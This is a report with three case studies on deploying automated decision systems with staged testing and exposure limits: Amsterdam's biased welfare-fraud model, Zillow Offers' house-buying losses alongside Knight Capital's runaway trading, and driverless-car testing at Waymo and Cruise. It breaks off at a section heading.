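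Most of what is publicly known comes from Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the public learned that the Dutch national government had been using an algorithm to look for fraud among parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years the authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and in 2021 the government resigned over it. Amsterdam had also been embarrassed by its own "Fraud Scorecard", which counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

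This time the city was unusually open. It gave the journalists its code and documents, and ran their tests on records that privacy law barred it from sharing. The results therefore depend on trusting the city's totals, as Lighthouse Reports acknowledges in its methodology, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier figures, but the differences did not change the findings.

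### Learning from past investigations

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each welfare application for irregularities and passes suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit the home unannounced, and the applicant may wait longer for money. Smart Check, the city's model, was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. Unlike a second reading in breast screening, an investigation places much of the burden on the person under review, so a system that escalates too readily does harm even if the investigators clear every innocent applicant.

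The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, and that the city aimed to keep vulnerable people out of this debt rather than catch as many fraudsters as possible. According to projections in internal documents, the model would save up to 125 people from debt collection and save the city €2.4 million a year.

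Nobody has a record of which applications are truly wrongful, so the developers used a proxy. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which the city had labelled "investigation-worthy" or not. These labels exist only for people someone had already decided to investigate. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, and Sennay Ghebreab, an AI researcher it consulted, points out that a model trained on past decisions can inherit their biases. The label may also have covered more than wrongdoing. More than half of the training cases carried it, but according to a city policy adviser's figures, more than half of the investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. The two figures may cover different cases, but even a model that predicted the label perfectly could have sent many blameless people to the investigators.

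The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which learns how much each input should raise or lower the score and adds up the contributions, so staff can see what produced a given result. Smart Check had 15 inputs, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, and it flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. Anyone could check how the model used its inputs, but this did not show whether the past investigators had been right.

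### A bias that reweighting removed

In the first serious test, in May 2022, the city ran the model on applications from the previous year, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. Withholding nationality and gender from the model had not prevented these disparities, because other inputs can differ between the groups.

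The city also ran the bias test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they deploy a model. The caseworkers' errors were skewed in the opposite direction to the model's, with more wrongful flags for women and Dutch nationals.

Whether a model counts as biased depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports give these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
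|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show a bias against non-Dutch applicants. The last shows a bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often mistaken. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the last measure because it considered it too narrowly focused on efficiency.

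That choice still allows unequal treatment of blameless people. Dividing the second row by the third gives the share of each group not worth investigating, which is 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch ones. If the city had brought the non-Dutch figure in the second row down to 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of blameless non-Dutch applicants (13.7 divided by 0.40), compared with 26% of blameless Dutch ones. The gap in the last row would also have widened. If the model kept all its correct flags, only 28% of its flags on non-Dutch applicants would have been wrong, against 40% for the Dutch. That gap did grow substantially after the city's correction.

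The correction was to reweight the training data, making some past cases count more than others. The city's weights followed the pattern in this example. Suppose the data hold 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators labelled 40 of the first group and 60 of the second as investigation-worthy. The developers can count each labelled Western case 1.25 times and each labelled non-Western case 0.83 times, and do the reverse for the unlabelled cases. Each group then counts as 50 labelled and 50 unlabelled cases, so an applicant's group alone no longer helps the model predict the label.

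It worked on the recorded data. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags. But the city had not tried to correct other disparities, and the one between men and women remained. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened. The city had not looked at parenthood in its bias analysis. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that equal figures for migrants as a whole could hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes.

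In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. Before the pilot, the city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's public entry in the Algorithm Register, that the model could judge better than its staff which applications to investigate, and that it treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic.

### Nearly 1,600 live applications

The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the city's entry, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

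The model flagged applications but did not decide anyone's benefits. One enforcement employee checked whether a flagged application deserved an investigation, another carried it out, and a third person, in the income department, made the final decision. Unflagged applications went to ordinary income staff, who could still refer them for investigation. The city also wrote instructions and trained staff to guard against automation bias.

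Accounts differ on whether the pilot had a proper comparison. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the two on live cases. The procedure in the Algorithm Register fits the second account better, because staff checked the model's flags and did not screen the applications independently. The city therefore had to compare the pilot with the caseworkers' earlier record. If it had sent a random half of the applications to caseworkers, as in an A/B test, it could have ruled out a change in the applicants as the cause of any difference.

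In the pilot, the model increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and its chance of finding an application worth investigating was barely different from the caseworkers'. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals. The caseworkers had wrongly flagged the same groups more often, so the model repeated this bias in the process it was meant to improve. Applicants with children also had a higher risk of being wrongly flagged.

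### Why the live results differed

The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A score learned from the training cases therefore meant something different when applied to the people caseworkers normally saw.

Suppose exactly half of the training cases were worth investigating, and a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance that a training case was one of them. The odds at that score were then 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27. Suppose also that only 7% of live applications are worth investigating, so the odds before scoring are 0.07 to 0.93, or about 0.075. By Bayes' rule, the same score gives live odds of 1.27 × 0.075, or about 0.096, which is a probability of about 9%. Under the cost rule, investigating at that probability makes sense only if missing a wrongful claim does more than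 11 times as much harm as a needless investigation. The threshold would have had to be about 0.94 for a flag to mean at least a 56% chance in live use.

The true share of wrongful applications may not be 7%, but Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and would have been easy to raise. The city had run the model on a year of ordinary applications before the pilot, so simply counting the flags should have given it some warning.

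The reversed bias is harder to explain, and the change in the mix of cases would have had the opposite effect. In the example above, equal shares of the two groups were wrongly flagged, but blameless non-Dutch applicants still had a higher chance of being flagged, 34% against 26%. When nearly all applicants are blameless, those percentages are close to the share of each group wrongly flagged, so non-Dutch applicants should have been wrongly flagged more often.

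The correction may have overshot. Reweighting offsets the link between nationality and outcome in the old data, and if that link was weaker among 2023 applicants, the same weights would flag too many Dutch applicants. Alternatively, the staff who judged the flags may have cleared Dutch applicants more readily than others with similar files. Dutch applicants would then show more wrongful flags even if the model treated everyone alike. The caseworkers' own record had the same pattern, which fits this second explanation, but the experts who checked the first model's flags had found the opposite pattern.

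Chance may also have contributed to the gap, because 1,600 applications are too few to measure it well. Suppose half came from women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, or 120 people. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 146 women wrongly flagged. If the model treated men and women identically, chance would still produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in twelve. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap at the usual 5% significance level, the city would have needed about 4,000 applications, or between seven and ten months at the pilot's pace. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, which was reasonable given these numbers. He conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating.

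### The council that said no

In autumn 2021, city staff first presented Smart Check to Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent people affected by welfare policy. In response to the council's criticism, staff reduced the number of inputs and removed age, but the council was still unconvinced after two more meetings. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. It added that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on everyone who applied was "disproportionate".

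The city went ahead with Smart Check. De Koning thought the council would never have agreed, because its members had "too much emotion" about the benefit system and feared another scandal. A city web page, Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, later listed Smart Check as an example of involving citizens and credited the council with "valuable input", but did not mention that the council had asked the city to stop.

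Elected politicians had even less influence. City council members learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month it was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt that officials were telling the council about a decision rather than asking it to make one.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The €500,000 figure is rough because existing teams did much of the work. The total is less than three months of the savings the city had hoped for.

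### Michigan's automatic accusations

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's MiDAS system issued fraud determinations against people who had claimed unemployment benefits, with little or no human review. According to the Pulitzer Center article, Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, 25 times the number of applications in Amsterdam's entire pilot.

Amsterdam limited the harm from errors in two ways. The pilot covered a few months of applications in one city, and several employees had to miss a wrong flag before anyone could lose a benefit because of it. But the pilot led to more investigations than before, and the employees could not spare blameless applicants the harm of being investigated, such as having to hand over bank statements.

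### A cheap failure or an avoidable one

On the favourable reading, staged testing worked. The offline tests caught one bias, the pilot caught another they had missed, and the city stopped before applying the model to everyone who applied for welfare. If the city's projected gains were sound, even a one-in-four chance of a single successful year would have justified the spending.

Critics reply that the project should never have got that far. IJmker asked whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to assistance but never apply for it. Their objections, and the Participation Council's, would apply even if the pilot had succeeded, because an algorithm with equal error rates would still have profiled every applicant to find the 3% who commit fraud.

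Both readings are largely right, because they concern different questions. The tests measured the model's accuracy and even-handedness well enough to prevent a bad rollout, but no test could settle whether the city should be scoring applicants at all. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have expanded the system over the objections of the people it was meant to help.

The critics have the stronger case on the order of events. Testing should start with the test that takes the least effort and could end the project, and asking whether the aim was acceptable took three meetings. The Participation Council gave its answer in March 2022, two months before the first bias test. Its advice did not bind the city, and stopping then would not have recovered two years of work, but the advice was a good reason to put the question to the elected council before the pilot instead of merely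 announcing the pilot. The city has since moved some way in this direction. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a letter to the local audit office, the city executive promised to require its own approval for high-risk algorithms and to discuss with the city council how to deal with bias.

Stopping the model did not make the screening of applications fair, because it returned the work to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, calls this "a bit like no decision". In its letter, the executive agrees with the audit office that human bias is at least as hard to detect as an algorithm's, yet the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff. To check caseworkers for the same problems as the model, the city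 could have a second person judge a random sample of applications without knowing which ones the caseworker had flagged.

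## Automated buying with and without limits: Zillow Offers, Knight Capital and the US Market Access Rule

Amsterdam stopped its welfare-fraud model after nearly 1,600 live applications. Zillow, the US property website, owned or had agreed to buy about 18,000 homes when it abandoned a business that depended on forecasting house prices. Knight Capital, a stockbroker, had a simpler problem. It released faulty software and lost about $460 million because the software kept trading for 45 minutes. Both companies' losses depended as much on how much they had bought as on what had gone wrong.

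### A business built on a forecast

Zillow Offers, which ran from 2018 to 2021, bought homes directly from owners, repaired them and resold them. Companies that do this are known as instant buyers, or iBuyers. Owners got a quick, certain sale and paid Zillow a fee. On Zillow's November 2021 earnings call, chief executive Rich Barton said the aim had been to act as a market maker, earning a small margin on each sale, rather than to bet on prices. That required accurate forecasts of what each home would sell for three to six months later. Zillow tested its forecasting on historical data and in simulations. It told investors that it aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even.

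Zillow already published the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of a home's current value. Its annual report for 2021, *Form 10-K*, gives the estimate's median error as 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for other homes. Much of the gap is probably due to the asking price, which helps the model estimate the value of listed homes. Instant buyers typically buy homes that are not on the market, according to a Zillow report on the industry, so the estimate is usually less accurate for the homes they buy. Zillow Offers also had to predict how prices would change before it resold each home.

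In 2021 Zillow's forecasts missed in both directions. Prices rose faster than it had expected, and in the second quarter it made an average of 5.76% on the homes it sold. By November it expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth quarter. Barton told investors that the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible" (Inman, 2021).

Most of the buying came just before the losses appeared. In the third quarter Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million that quarter, to what it now expected to get for them. It forecast another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet finished buying.

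On 18 October Zillow stopped signing new contracts, blaming a shortage of renovation capacity. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). The next day, 2 November, Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Write-downs for the full year came to $407.9 million, less than the company had expected in November. Including other costs, the division that contained Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax.

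### Why owners accept the wrong offers

A buyer whose forecasts are right on average can still lose money, because owners decide which offers to accept. Suppose Zillow's forecasts are unbiased, their errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5%, and Zillow offers each owner the forecast price. Suppose also that owners know what their homes are worth and accept only offers of at least that much.

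Half the owners then get an offer that is too high and accept it, and the other half decline. The positive half of a normal distribution averages √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations, so Zillow overpays by 4% on average, or $16,000 on a $400,000 home. Real owners are less well informed. If they accept 80% of the offers that are too high and 20% of those that are too low, the average overpayment is 0.8 × 4% − 0.2 × 4%, or 2.4%, which alone is more than the 2% Zillow allowed itself.

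Economists call this adverse selection. *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, a teaching case from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, lists it as one possible reason for the failure. The same selection effect is behind Goodhart's law, except that here the sellers do the selecting.

Lower offers don't solve the problem if owners insist on full value. If Zillow cut every offer by 5%, only the 16% of owners whose homes it had overvalued by more than 5% would accept, and it would still overpay them by 2.6% on average. The business can work only because some owners will take less in return for a quick sale. Suppose every owner would accept as little as 5% below value, and Zillow offers 5% below its forecast. Zillow would still earn less than 5% per home on average, because owners would accept only when the forecast was too high, and the average error on those homes would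 reduce its margin.

| Standard deviation of the forecast error | Average result per home bought |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3% gain |
| 5% | 1% gain |
| 10% | 3% loss |

If the Zestimate's errors were normally distributed, its published median errors would correspond to standard deviations of about 3.9% for listed homes and 10.8% for unlisted ones. Zillow used more information than the Zestimate to make its offers, so the error in its offers was probably between the two.

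An error about the whole market does more damage because it affects every offer at once. With the same 5% standard deviation, if forecasts are 4% too low for all homes in one quarter, 21% of owners accept and Zillow earns 2.2% per home. If forecasts are 4% too high in the next quarter, 79% accept and Zillow loses 0.8% per home. The two market errors cancel out, but Zillow loses money overall because it buys nearly four times as many homes in the quarter when forecasts are too high. The real figures for 2021 look similar, with a good margin in the second quarter and a surge of purchases in the third.

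Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer went on to sell to it. Barton presented this as a failure to serve customers, but it should also have worried the people checking the forecasts. In the example, if the owners of the most overvalued tenth of homes are the ones who accept, the forecasts for those homes are 8.8% too high on average. Most sellers surely declined for other reasons, so the true figure would have been lower. A test on historical sales can't measure this error, because those records cover homes in general, not just those whose owners would have accepted. Zillow could have measured it by paying for independent valuations of a random sample of the homes whose owners accepted its offers.

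### The pressure to buy more

Zillow's annual report lists the number of homes sold as a key metric, describing it as an indicator of the service's adoption by customers and its ability to generate revenue. In 2021, sales rose from 5,337 homes to 15,436 and revenue from $1.7 billion to $6.0 billion, but the division's loss before tax also grew, from $320 million to $881 million. Volume was a poor proxy for a sound business because a company can always buy more homes by paying more for them. Growth was a sensible aim as long as each home roughly broke even, since Barton had told investors that the business would become consistently profitable only at scale.

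Much of the public account of how Zillow pursued volume comes from allegations in an investor lawsuit that no court has yet tested at trial. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarises the complaint, which relies partly on former employees. The complaint alleges that executives were intent on buying 5,000 homes a month by 2024. At first, a pricing expert reviewed the Zestimate for each home before Zillow made an initial offer. In February 2021, Zillow began using the Zestimate itself as the initial offer in some markets, without the expert's review.

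According to the complaint, the company was still missing its purchasing targets that spring because its models underestimated how fast prices were rising. It responded with "Project Ketchup", raising its offers above what both the algorithm and the analysts recommended. From about June to August, the increases averaged 4% to 8%. The same court's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024) describes purchasing managers adding as much as 7%, and says purchases more than doubled in one quarter. To save money, Zillow also allegedly cut the scope of renovations and the rates it paid for them. Contractors began refusing the work, and unsold homes piled up while the market slowed.

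If this account is right, the forecast was not the main cause of the losses. Zillow had about 9,800 homes in stock when it closed the business, so the $304 million write-down comes to about $31,000 per home, or 8% of the average sale price that year. Increases of 4% to 8% could explain at least half of that. The comparison is rough, because the write-down also allowed for selling costs and Zillow may have bought some of the homes without an increase. But it suggests that returning people to pricing decisions would not have been enough, because the people who did intervene in the prices had the same volume target.

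National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Seeks Dismissal Of Consolidated Class Action Lawsuit* (2022) reports Zillow's argument that securities law does not protect investors from unforeseeable events or from risks a company has disclosed. The judge let most of the case continue, at a stage when a court must assume that the complaint's factual allegations are true. Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives a trial date of September 2027.

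Other instant buyers' results support both sides. Zillow's industry report found that resale markups fell significantly across all of them in the third quarter of 2021. Opendoor, the largest competitor, wrote down $573 million a year later, and *One Year Later* (2022) calculates that its write-down per home was nearly identical to Zillow's. So a company without Project Ketchup could lose as much per home. However, Redfin, a smaller competitor, anticipated the slowdown. According to RealTrends (2021), its chief executive, Glenn Kelman, said it had begun lowering its offers in March 2021 and by June was assuming that homes would lose value before it could sell them. Its property division made a profit of about $20,000 in the third quarter, on sales of only 388 homes.

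### What a cap on homes would have changed

When Zillow closed the business, it held about 9,800 homes and had another 8,200 under contract, according to RISMedia (2021), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Since Zillow bought about 6,650 more homes than it sold in the third quarter, it must have started the quarter with roughly 3,150. If it had capped its stock at 3,200 homes, the same write-down of $31,000 per home would have led to a loss of about $100 million instead of $304 million.

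The cap would also have had to include homes under contract. Otherwise Zillow could have stayed within the cap while committing to buy thousands more homes, and it expected to lose about another $250 million on those contracts. A cap of 3,200 covering both owned homes and homes under contract would have reduced the combined loss Zillow forecast in November from about $550 million to about $100 million.

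Such a limit would have slowed Zillow's growth. The number of homes a company holds equals its monthly purchases multiplied by the months it keeps each one. If a resale takes four months, buying 5,000 homes a month means holding 20,000, worth nearly $8 billion at 2021 prices. A cap of 3,200 homes would have allowed only 800 purchases a month, so Zillow would have had to abandon or postpone its growth target. At the second quarter's margin, it would also have lost about $22,000 in profit on every home it turned away.

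A better rule would have raised the cap in steps, as in a gradual software rollout, each time a batch of resales came within 2% of breaking even. Each step would have taken three to six months, because it takes that long to find out whether the forecast for a home was right. Zillow roughly tripled its stock within one quarter, so it bought most of those homes before it had any resale prices to check its forecasts against.

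The closure was in effect a late hard stop. *One Year Later* estimates that it probably saved Zillow at least a billion dollars in further losses. Zillow (2022) told shareholders that it closed the business because expanding further was too risky, would make earnings too volatile and served too few customers. All three concerns applied just as well before the buying surge.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

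Knight's loss on 1 August 2012 happened because a technician had missed one computer during an update. It was not a proxy-objective failure, since the software wasn't optimising a bad measure. The case is relevant because a limit on exposure can contain a loss whatever its cause, and Knight had limits that could not stop its trading. The account below follows *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

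Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router took each customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had filled the parent. Knight wrote new code for a programme for small investors that the New York Stock Exchange was starting on 1 August. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg.

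Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages. A technician missed the eighth server, and Knight did not require a second person to check. Installing in stages did not reveal the mistake because the new programme did not open until 1 August.

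From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. Knight's technicians tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the other seven servers, so the flag triggered Power Peg on those servers too.

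In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of others that it had sold without owning. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

### What has to happen before an order leaves

The Market Access Rule, formally Rule 15c3-5, already applied to Knight. The SEC adopted it in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to an exchange, who had to comply with its main provisions from July 2011. It requires automatic checks on orders before they reach the market and regular reviews of whether the checks work.

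| The rule's requirement | What Knight had | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Block orders that would take the firm or a customer past a pre-set capital or credit limit | Position limits for some trading groups, and a screen that showed positions after each trade | Nothing connected a firm-wide limit to the router |
| Block erroneous orders, such as duplicates or those outside set prices or sizes | Checks before orders reached SMARS, and a price limit of 9.5% from the market | No check compared what left SMARS with what had entered it, and the price limit did not cover these orders |
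| Review the controls regularly, with a yearly certificate from the chief executive | Reviews and a signed certificate | The reviews never considered a fault in SMARS, and the certificate vouched only for "processes" |

Trades that Knight's system could not match to a customer's order went into an account with a $2 million limit. Knight's unwanted positions grew to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. At that average rate, about $2.5 million a second, they would have passed the limit in about one second. Senior staff noticed a large position building up in the account when the market opened, but their screen showed no limits and raised no alarms. In heavy trading, it also fell behind and showed wrong figures.

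A limit that blocked orders would have kept Knight's loss small. If its router, SMARS, had stopped when unwanted positions reached $100 million, the fault would have lasted about 40 seconds at the average rate. The same 7% loss on those positions would have come to $7 million. A false alarm would have delayed legitimate customers' orders, since SMARS handled about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, but the fault was costing Knight about $10 million a minute.

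Knight already had such a stop for some strategies in one trading group, where trading halted automatically when losses passed a limit. In October 2011, one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million after using leftover test data to quote prices. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether others could also send erroneous orders. Its compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule, largely by listing its existing controls and confirming that each worked as intended, a method that couldn't reveal missing controls.

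Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was much larger than the penalty and gave other brokers a much stronger reason to check their own routers. The rule requires "pre-set" thresholds but lets each firm choose its own, so a firm could comply with the wording and still set a limit high enough to permit a ruinous loss.

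### Price bands and trading halts

Exchanges' own safeguards respond to prices, whereas the Market Access Rule acts on a single firm's orders before they reach the exchange. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when many US shares plunged and recovered within minutes, regulators and exchanges developed price bands known as limit up-limit down, which took effect in stages from April 2013. A share may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, does so again at 13%, and ends trading for the day at 20%.

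These bands would have caught only part of Knight's trading. The SEC's order reports that in 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In the other 79, it could have built up unwanted positions without moving prices that much. The band also moves with the price, so a share that rises 1% every five minutes gains about 9% in 45 minutes without coming near a 5% band. The market-wide halt would not have helped either, because Knight was buying some stocks and selling others. Price bands protect other investors from extreme prices, but they don't limit one firm's losses.

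Trading halts also harm people who did nothing wrong, because nobody can sell during a halt, including investors who need the cash. The prospect of a halt may also make one more likely, since some investors who expect trading to stop at a 7% fall will sell at 6% to avoid being trapped. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out this argument, now called the magnet effect, in 1994.

The best-known case is from China in January 2016, when a new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 4 and 7 January, the market hit the first threshold, reopened and fell to the second within minutes. The authorities suspended the rule after four days of trading. The timing is consistent with investors rushing to sell before the market closed, but prices might have fallen that far without the rule, and thresholds only two percentage points apart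 left little room for a recovery.

The US evidence is less alarming. In March 2020 the S&P 500 fell far enough to trigger the 7% halt on four days, but it did not go on to fall 13% on any of them. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that pauses in single stocks tended to break price trends and helped the market find a new price, but that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose afterwards. The study also found that traders behaved differently when they expected a pause. A halt therefore seems to give traders time to think but also to make trading rougher when the market reopens.

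A broker's own limit has the advantage that it should not set off the same rush, because other traders can't see it and so have no reason to hurry to trade before it takes effect.

Both kinds of safeguard were still in force in April 2025, when US shares fell sharply after the government announced new tariffs. On 4 April the S&P 500 lost about 6%, less than the 7% fall that would have halted trading. Longer trading hours are a newer difficulty. In November 2024 the SEC approved 24X, an exchange that planned to trade for 23 hours each weekday, but the price bands covered only the regular session from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. The Market Access Rule still requires brokers to check their orders at any time of day.

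## Driverless cars: staged testing, limited areas and remote help

Companies that run driverless taxis use all three defences at once. They test the cars in stages, restrict the roads and conditions in which the cars may drive, and keep people on call to respond when a car requests help. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest such company in the United States. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, competed with it in San Francisco until a collision in October 2023. Knight Capital could have stopped its software from adding to the losses by switching it off. Waymo and Cruise could not rely on stopping their cars in the same way, because a car that stops in the wrong place can block a fire engine.

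### From simulation to paying passengers

A company first tests new driving software in simulations of recorded and invented traffic. It then tests the software on a closed course, where staff can stage hazards, such as a dummy that slides out from behind a parked van. On public roads, a trained employee called a safety driver sits at the wheel and takes over when something goes wrong. The company next removes the safety driver and carries only its own employees, then opens the service to the paying public. Waymo took more than a decade to reach that last stage. It began as a Google project in 2009, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), and first offered driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020.

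California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits for the later stages, approving testing with a safety driver, then driverless testing, then commercial use. FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* reports that draft rules for heavy trucks would require 500,000 miles at each of the two testing stages. By the rule of three, 500,000 miles without a serious crash would show, with 95% confidence, only that such crashes happen less than once in about 167,000 miles, which is roughly 13 years of driving for an average American. Testing over that distance can therefore reveal a bad system, but it is too short to establish that a system is good.

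A permit also sets an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the state has approved the car. Waymo describes its system as Level 4, meaning it does all the driving without human help, but only within such limits, and must bring itself to a safe stop if something fails. The domain is a form of bounded exposure that the state and the company can widen step by step. In November 2025 the DMV extended Waymo's area from the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and Los Angeles to the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California (CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025)). Waymo still needed approval from a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, to carry passengers in San Diego.

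Software can easily keep a car inside a mapped area. Keeping it to approved conditions is harder, because an approved road may be flooded or full of construction workers the next day, and the car has to detect that the road no longer meets those conditions.

### Takeovers and simulated collisions

Serious crashes are too rare to guide everyday development, so companies and regulators have used proxies. The best known is miles per disengagement, the average distance a test car covers before a human takes over. California has long collected these figures from companies that test with safety drivers, and journalists have often used them to rank the companies.

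Waymo reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. An anonymous former remote operator at Waymo told Reuters that he had to disengage the system and intervene about 30 times a day. In a letter, the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, who has investigated the industry, compared the two figures and called the discrepancy unexplained. Both could be accurate, because California counted only takeovers that followed a technical failure or were needed for safety, and let the companies judge which ones qualified.

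The choice of roads also distorts the comparison. Suppose two companies have identical cars, which need a takeover every 1,000 miles in a city centre and every 20,000 miles in a suburb. A company that does 90% of its testing in the suburb will report about 6,900 miles per disengagement, and one that does 90% in the city will report about 1,100. A company could also improve its figure by telling safety drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which would make the tests more dangerous.

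Crash rates in the same city are a fairer comparison, and Waymo's was much lower than Cruise's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) calculated crashes per million miles in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1, close to the 15.5 for human Uber drivers, while Cruise's had 58.6 in its pilot and 63.9 in commercial service. The Cruise figures rest on only about 44 crashes, and the rates don't account for how severe the crashes were. Even so, California had allowed both companies to carry passengers without a driver, although Cruise's cars crashed about four times as often as Waymo's.

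Waymo makes better use of takeovers by simulating what would have happened if the software had stayed in control, counting any contact as a simulated collision. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles with safety drivers. Over that distance, Waymo's car ran into the back of another vehicle only once, in simulation, after the other driver cut in and immediately braked. This method excludes takeovers that weren't needed to avoid a collision, but its results depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

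Waymo has used similar modelling to defend itself after a real crash. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The company said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The comparison is informative about braking, but it assumes the human would also have started at 17 mph, and a careful human might have driven more slowly past a school with children about. Federal investigators are examining how the cars are meant to behave in school zones.

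### What the mileage shows about injuries and deaths

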